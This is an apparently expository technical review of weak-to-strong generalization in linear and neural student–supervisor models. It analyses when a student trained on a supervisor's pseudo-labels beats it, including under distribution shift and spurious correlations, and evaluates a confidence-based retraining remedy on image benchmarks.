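| 200 labels | 26 to 94 student features, or more than 430 | up to 25 student features, or 95 to 429 |

The losses in the middle occur when the number of labels is close to the number of features. Least squares is very unstable there because the labels barely determine the weights. Someone who tested this student with 100 labels and then with 400 would conclude that more labels hurt, but would conclude the opposite after testing it with 1,000.

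Zeinalpour and Najafi's simulations (200 runs in this setting) closely matched the finite-p version of their formula, except near that point of instability. The large-p limits are less accurate. In another setting, with k = 80, N_T = 64 and N_S = 320, the limit predicts a gain starting at about 686 labels, but in the simulation it started at about 761. When the student had fewer than k features or fewer than k labels, it did worse than its supervisor throughout, as predicted.

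Their theorem covers only the sign of the gain, and the gain can be small. If the supervisor has fewer than k features, its risk stays near 1 − N_T/k as p grows. A student that passes the thresholds copies almost all of this error, because it can express nearly every function of the relevant coordinates. It averages out only the weight on the irrelevant coordinates, and the resulting gain shrinks in proportion to 1/p (own derivation).

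If the supervisor has more than k features, its risk itself shrinks in proportion to 1/p, and with unlimited labels the student removes a fixed share of it,

(1 − (N_S − k)/(p − k)) × (1 − M/(N_S − k)).

The first factor is the share of the supervisor's error that the student averages out, and the second accounts for what the student's own features cannot represent (own derivation). With p = 400, k = 20 and N_T = 40, the best student has about 110 features and removes 58% of the supervisor's risk. A student with 200 features removes 46%, and one with 400 removes none. Even the best of these students has risk that falls only as 1/p, while the quadratic floor falls as 1/p².

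## When the student's inputs differ from the supervisor's

So far, the supervisor's training inputs, the student's inputs and the test inputs have all followed one distribution. P and Q depend on that distribution, because whether two functions are correlated depends on the inputs over which their product is averaged. If the student's inputs follow a different distribution, the student can copy an error that previously averaged out.

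### An averaged error that becomes a copied one

Suppose the student has the features 1 and x and can express the target, and the supervisor error is x² − 1. (All figures in this example are own calculations.) If x is standard normal, the student copies none of this error, as before. Now move the mean of the student's inputs to μ and write x = μ + t, where t is standard normal. The same error becomes

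x² − 1 = (t² − 1) + 2μt + μ².

The part t² − 1 still averages out. The rest, 2μx − μ², lies in the student's feature space, so the student copies it. The mean square of this copied part is 4μ² + μ⁴, which at μ = 0.5 is 1.06, out of 3.06 for the whole error.

Unlike structured supervisor errors, independent label noise stays uncorrelated with the student's features whatever the inputs are. It therefore still averages out when the inputs change, though it may do so more slowly.

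Whether the student still beats its supervisor depends on the test inputs. In this example, the student's risk happens to be the same on the shifted and original inputs, but the supervisor's risk differs.

| Mean of the student's inputs | Student's risk, unlimited labels | Supervisor's risk on the shifted inputs | Supervisor's risk on the original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 2 |
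| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

On the shifted inputs, the gain is 2 for every μ, the mean square of t² − 1. On the original inputs, it shrinks as μ grows and turns negative at about μ = 0.67, even though the student can express the target and has unlimited labels. The gain on the original inputs also no longer equals the mean squared disagreement between the two models. At μ = 0.5, the disagreement is 3.06 but the gain is 0.94.

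Misspecification error behaves the same way. In the two-feature example, the target is 2a, the supervisor predicts a + b and the student has only a. If a and b have correlation r in the student's inputs, the student learns (1 + r)a, because a then predicts part of b. On the original inputs, the student's risk is (1 − r)², compared with the supervisor's 2. A correlation of −0.5 raises the student's risk from 1 at r = 0 to 2.25, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 0.25 (own calculation). Changing the inputs can therefore help if the newly copied error offsets an old one.

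Buja and colleagues prove in *Models as Approximations I* that the best linear fit depends on the input distribution if and only if the function being fitted is nonlinear in the features. For a student, that function is the supervisor. Only a student that can express its supervisor's prediction exactly is therefore unaffected by every change in the input distribution, and such a student copies all of the supervisor's error. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence on the input distribution. By that definition, any student that averages out part of its supervisor's prediction is misspecified for its labels, even if it can express the target.

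### Two different mismatches

The supervisor may label inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the student may be tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. For a least-squares student that can express the target and has unlimited labels, only the second mismatch can make the gain negative. If the test inputs match the student's training inputs, the earlier gain formula applies and the gain is at least zero, however badly the supervisor does on those inputs.

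A neural network student can be less accurate than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ImageNet photographs. They trained students on pseudo-labelled images from ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-C too. The student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption, but more accurate on uncorrupted images. In the linear setting, a poorer supervisor alone would not produce this reversal. Corruption may also make the target harder to express with the student's features, which would raise ‖Qf‖², and classification accuracy need not follow squared error (own observation).

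### A model with core and group features

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes both mismatches for a population with a majority and a minority group. A spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier may have to distinguish cows, which mostly appear in front of pastures, from camels, which mostly appear in front of deserts. A cow in a desert then belongs to the minority group.

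In their model, d_z core features describe the animal. They are independent standard normal variables, and the target is a weighted sum of them. A few group features encode whether the background is typical. These have variance v and a mean that differs between the groups, and the target does not depend on them.

The supervisor has every core feature and every product of a core feature with one of p_w − 1 group features. This gives it d_w = p_w d_z features. The products let it weigh the same evidence about the animal differently against different backgrounds. The correct weight on every product is zero, but noise in the training labels gives the supervisor wrong weights. The student has the core features and their products with p_s − 1 group features of its own, where p_s is at most p_w. Both models can therefore express the target, and all of the supervisor's error is estimation error.

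Each model's group features correspond to perpendicular directions in a common space. The similarity matrix Ξ contains the cosines of the angles between the supervisor's directions and the student's. The quantity p_sw is 1 plus the sum of the squared entries of Ξ. It equals the correlation dimension from the earlier analysis of noisy supervisors divided by d_z. If the two models' group features are unrelated, Ξ is zero and p_sw is 1, because the models share only the core features.

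The minority makes up a share η_ℓ of the supervisor's labelled examples, η_u of the student's unlabelled inputs and η_t of the test inputs. The vectors μ_w and μ_s give the distance between the groups' means in the supervisor's and the student's group features. As d_z, n and N grow in proportion, Liu and colleagues obtain

supervisor's risk = (σ²d_z/n) × [p_w + (η_t − η_ℓ)²‖μ_w‖²/v]

student's risk = (σ²d_z/n) × [p_sw + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_w + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_s‖²/v + A],

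where A = (d_z/N)(p_w − p_sw)[p_s + (η_t − η_u)²‖μ_s‖²/v].

The terms p_w and p_sw are the ordinary effects of label noise, and A is the averaged part, which disappears as N grows. If all three shares are equal, the formulas reduce to those of Dong and colleagues for large n.

The remaining terms come from the differences in shares. For each core feature, the supervisor's weight error is a linear function of its group features. A fitted line's uncertainty is lowest at the average of its training data and grows away from it, so the supervisor's risk increases with the distance between η_t and η_ℓ. A student with unrelated group features cannot reproduce the line's slope. It learns only the line's value at the average of its own inputs, and the uncertainty of that value increases with the distance between η_u and η_ℓ (own derivation). This uncertainty doesn't depend on the test share η_t, so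 with unlimited labels such a student is equally accurate on both groups even if its supervisor is not.

If the student's group features resemble the supervisor's, the student also copies part of the slope. The term with Ξμ_s measures how much the copied part changes the error when the test share differs from η_u.

### When the shares match and when they differ

Let η_u equal η_ℓ and let N be unlimited. The supervisor's risk then exceeds the student's by

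(σ²d_z/n) × [p_w − p_sw + (η_t − η_ℓ)²(‖μ_w‖² − ‖Ξμ_s‖²)/v].

The difference p_w − p_sw is never negative, and it is zero only if both models have the same feature space. Liu and colleagues conclude that a student with enough pseudo-labels always gains when the shares match. This conclusion also requires Ξμ_s to be no longer than μ_w, unless the test share matches too (own observation). Otherwise, the student's features can introduce a difference between the groups that the supervisor's features barely capture.

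Setting η_u equal to η_t also works. Both risks then contain the same term, (η_u − η_ℓ)²‖μ_w‖²/v, and the gain is proportional to p_w − p_sw for any supervisor share (own observation). This is the earlier result for a student tested on its own input distribution. Under the formulas, a loss with unlimited labels therefore requires η_u to differ from both η_ℓ and η_t, apart from the exception for a long Ξμ_s.

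Liu and colleagues give an example with unrelated group features, η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1 and η_t = 0.5. The student does worse than the supervisor if ‖μ_w‖²/v exceeds 12.5(p_w − 1), however many pseudo-labels it has. I calculated the second column of the table from their formula with p_w = 2 and ‖μ_w‖²/v = 20, in units of σ²d_z/n.

| Minority share in the student's inputs | Risk by the published formula | Risk with two separate groups |
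|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.31 |
| Supervisor, for comparison | 2.2 | 2.07 |

The last column is necessary because the proof does not quite match the model it describes. A population with two separate groups contributes η‖μ_w‖² to the mean square of the supervisor's group features, but the proof uses η²‖μ_w‖², which is the smaller value for a single Gaussian whose mean moves as η changes. With a single Gaussian, a change in group share moves the student's inputs into a region that the supervisor's training data barely covered. With two groups, the supervisor has examples from both, and it learns the slope between them better the further apart they are.

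The last column assumes that the student's group features don't respond to the group at all. Under that assumption, no combination of shares up to one half produces a loss on balanced test data, but a loss on the majority group is still possible. For example, with η_ℓ = 0.05, η_u = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the supervisor's risk on the majority is 1.54 and the student's is 3.08 (own calculation). The advice to keep the shares close therefore still holds after the correction, although the published example no longer shows a failure.

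The formulas also require far more labelled examples than supervisor features, although the theorem assumes only n > d_w. With twice as many examples as features and equal shares, the supervisor's true risk is at least double what the formulas predict (own calculation).

### Simulations and image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues simulated the model with 2,048 core features and a student whose group features had little in common with the supervisor's. They set η_ℓ to 0.1 or 0.5 and varied η_u from 0 to 0.5. The gain was largest when η_u was close to η_ℓ, both on balanced test data and on the minority alone, and it fell when N was smaller. A mismatch reduced the gain in these simulations, but the plotted gains all stayed positive, between about 0.4 and 1.2. In a second set of simulations, the gain was smaller when the student and supervisor were more similar, and the best η_u moved away from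 η_ℓ as the student's group features responded more strongly to the group.

For real images, Liu and colleagues used five pretrained networks (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE), which form ten pairs. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a classifier on top. The less accurate network in each pair was the supervisor. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the original training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. BFFHQ links age with gender, ImageNet-9 links objects with backgrounds, and BG-COCO, which they assembled, links cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor scenes. All test sets were balanced.

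Supervisors were trained either on balanced data or on data with the original minority share, and then the minority share in the student's inputs was increased. The table counts the pairs whose gain in average accuracy changed as the theory predicts.

| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Imbalanced supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
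| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The result for balanced supervisors is weak evidence for the theory, because a larger minority share also brought the student's inputs closer to the test data, which should help even if the theory were wrong. The result for imbalanced supervisors is stronger evidence, because the gain fell in 32 of 40 cases even though the student's inputs again became more like the test data. Since the supervisor stayed the same, the lower gain means that the student became less accurate. Accuracy on the worst group showed the same pattern in 22 of 30 cases (ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group). The average gain across the pairs was positive on all four datasets when the student's inputs had the original minority share.

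These experiments support the predicted direction but can't identify the cause. In the theory, a supervisor with enough labelled examples ignores the background. A real supervisor whose features describe backgrounds better than birds may rely on the background however many examples it has. Its labels would then be wrong mostly on minority images, and adding such images would give the student more wrong labels (own observation). The fall in the gain could therefore come from copied misspecification error or from the estimation error in the formulas.

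### Retraining on confident examples

To counter a mismatch, Liu and colleagues train the student as usual and then retrain it on the fraction of its inputs where its predictions are most confident. They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − π^q)/q, where π is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label. Cross-entropy, the limit as q goes to zero, grows without bound as π approaches zero. With q = 0.7 the loss cannot exceed 1.43, so a few labels with very low π cannot dominate training. The method needs no information about which group an image belongs to.

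They tested it with a balanced supervisor and imbalanced student inputs, and with the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 comparisons that remained after excluding pairs in which the stronger model changed with the setting. The mean relative improvement over ordinary training was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. The largest worst-group gain was 32%, on Waterbirds with an imbalanced supervisor. On that dataset, the method's relative improvement in average accuracy was also 5 to 6 percentage points higher than that of the confidence term proposed by Burns and colleagues.

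Liu and colleagues chose the fraction and q by grid search, and they mention a validation set taken from the balanced test data. If they used that set for the search, the reported improvements depend on having some correctly labelled, balanced examples, which a practitioner may not have.

The linear theory explains the remedy in at most one of the two settings. With an imbalanced supervisor and balanced student inputs, almost all the confident examples came from the majority group. Selecting them lowers η_u towards η_ℓ, which should raise the gain. Selection did matter most here. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1.0. But the supervisor had also labelled nearly all the confident examples correctly, so the student may have benefited from cleaner labels instead. Comparing selection with a random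 subset that has the same group shares would separate the two explanations (own observation).

When the supervisor is balanced and the student's inputs are imbalanced, the minority share should be larger, according to the theory. If confidence favours the majority here as well, selection lowers that share instead. Yet the remedy improved average accuracy in all 35 comparisons in this setting, and its three failures all occurred in the setting that the theory seems to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from relying on any single one. Their regression model does not represent this effect.
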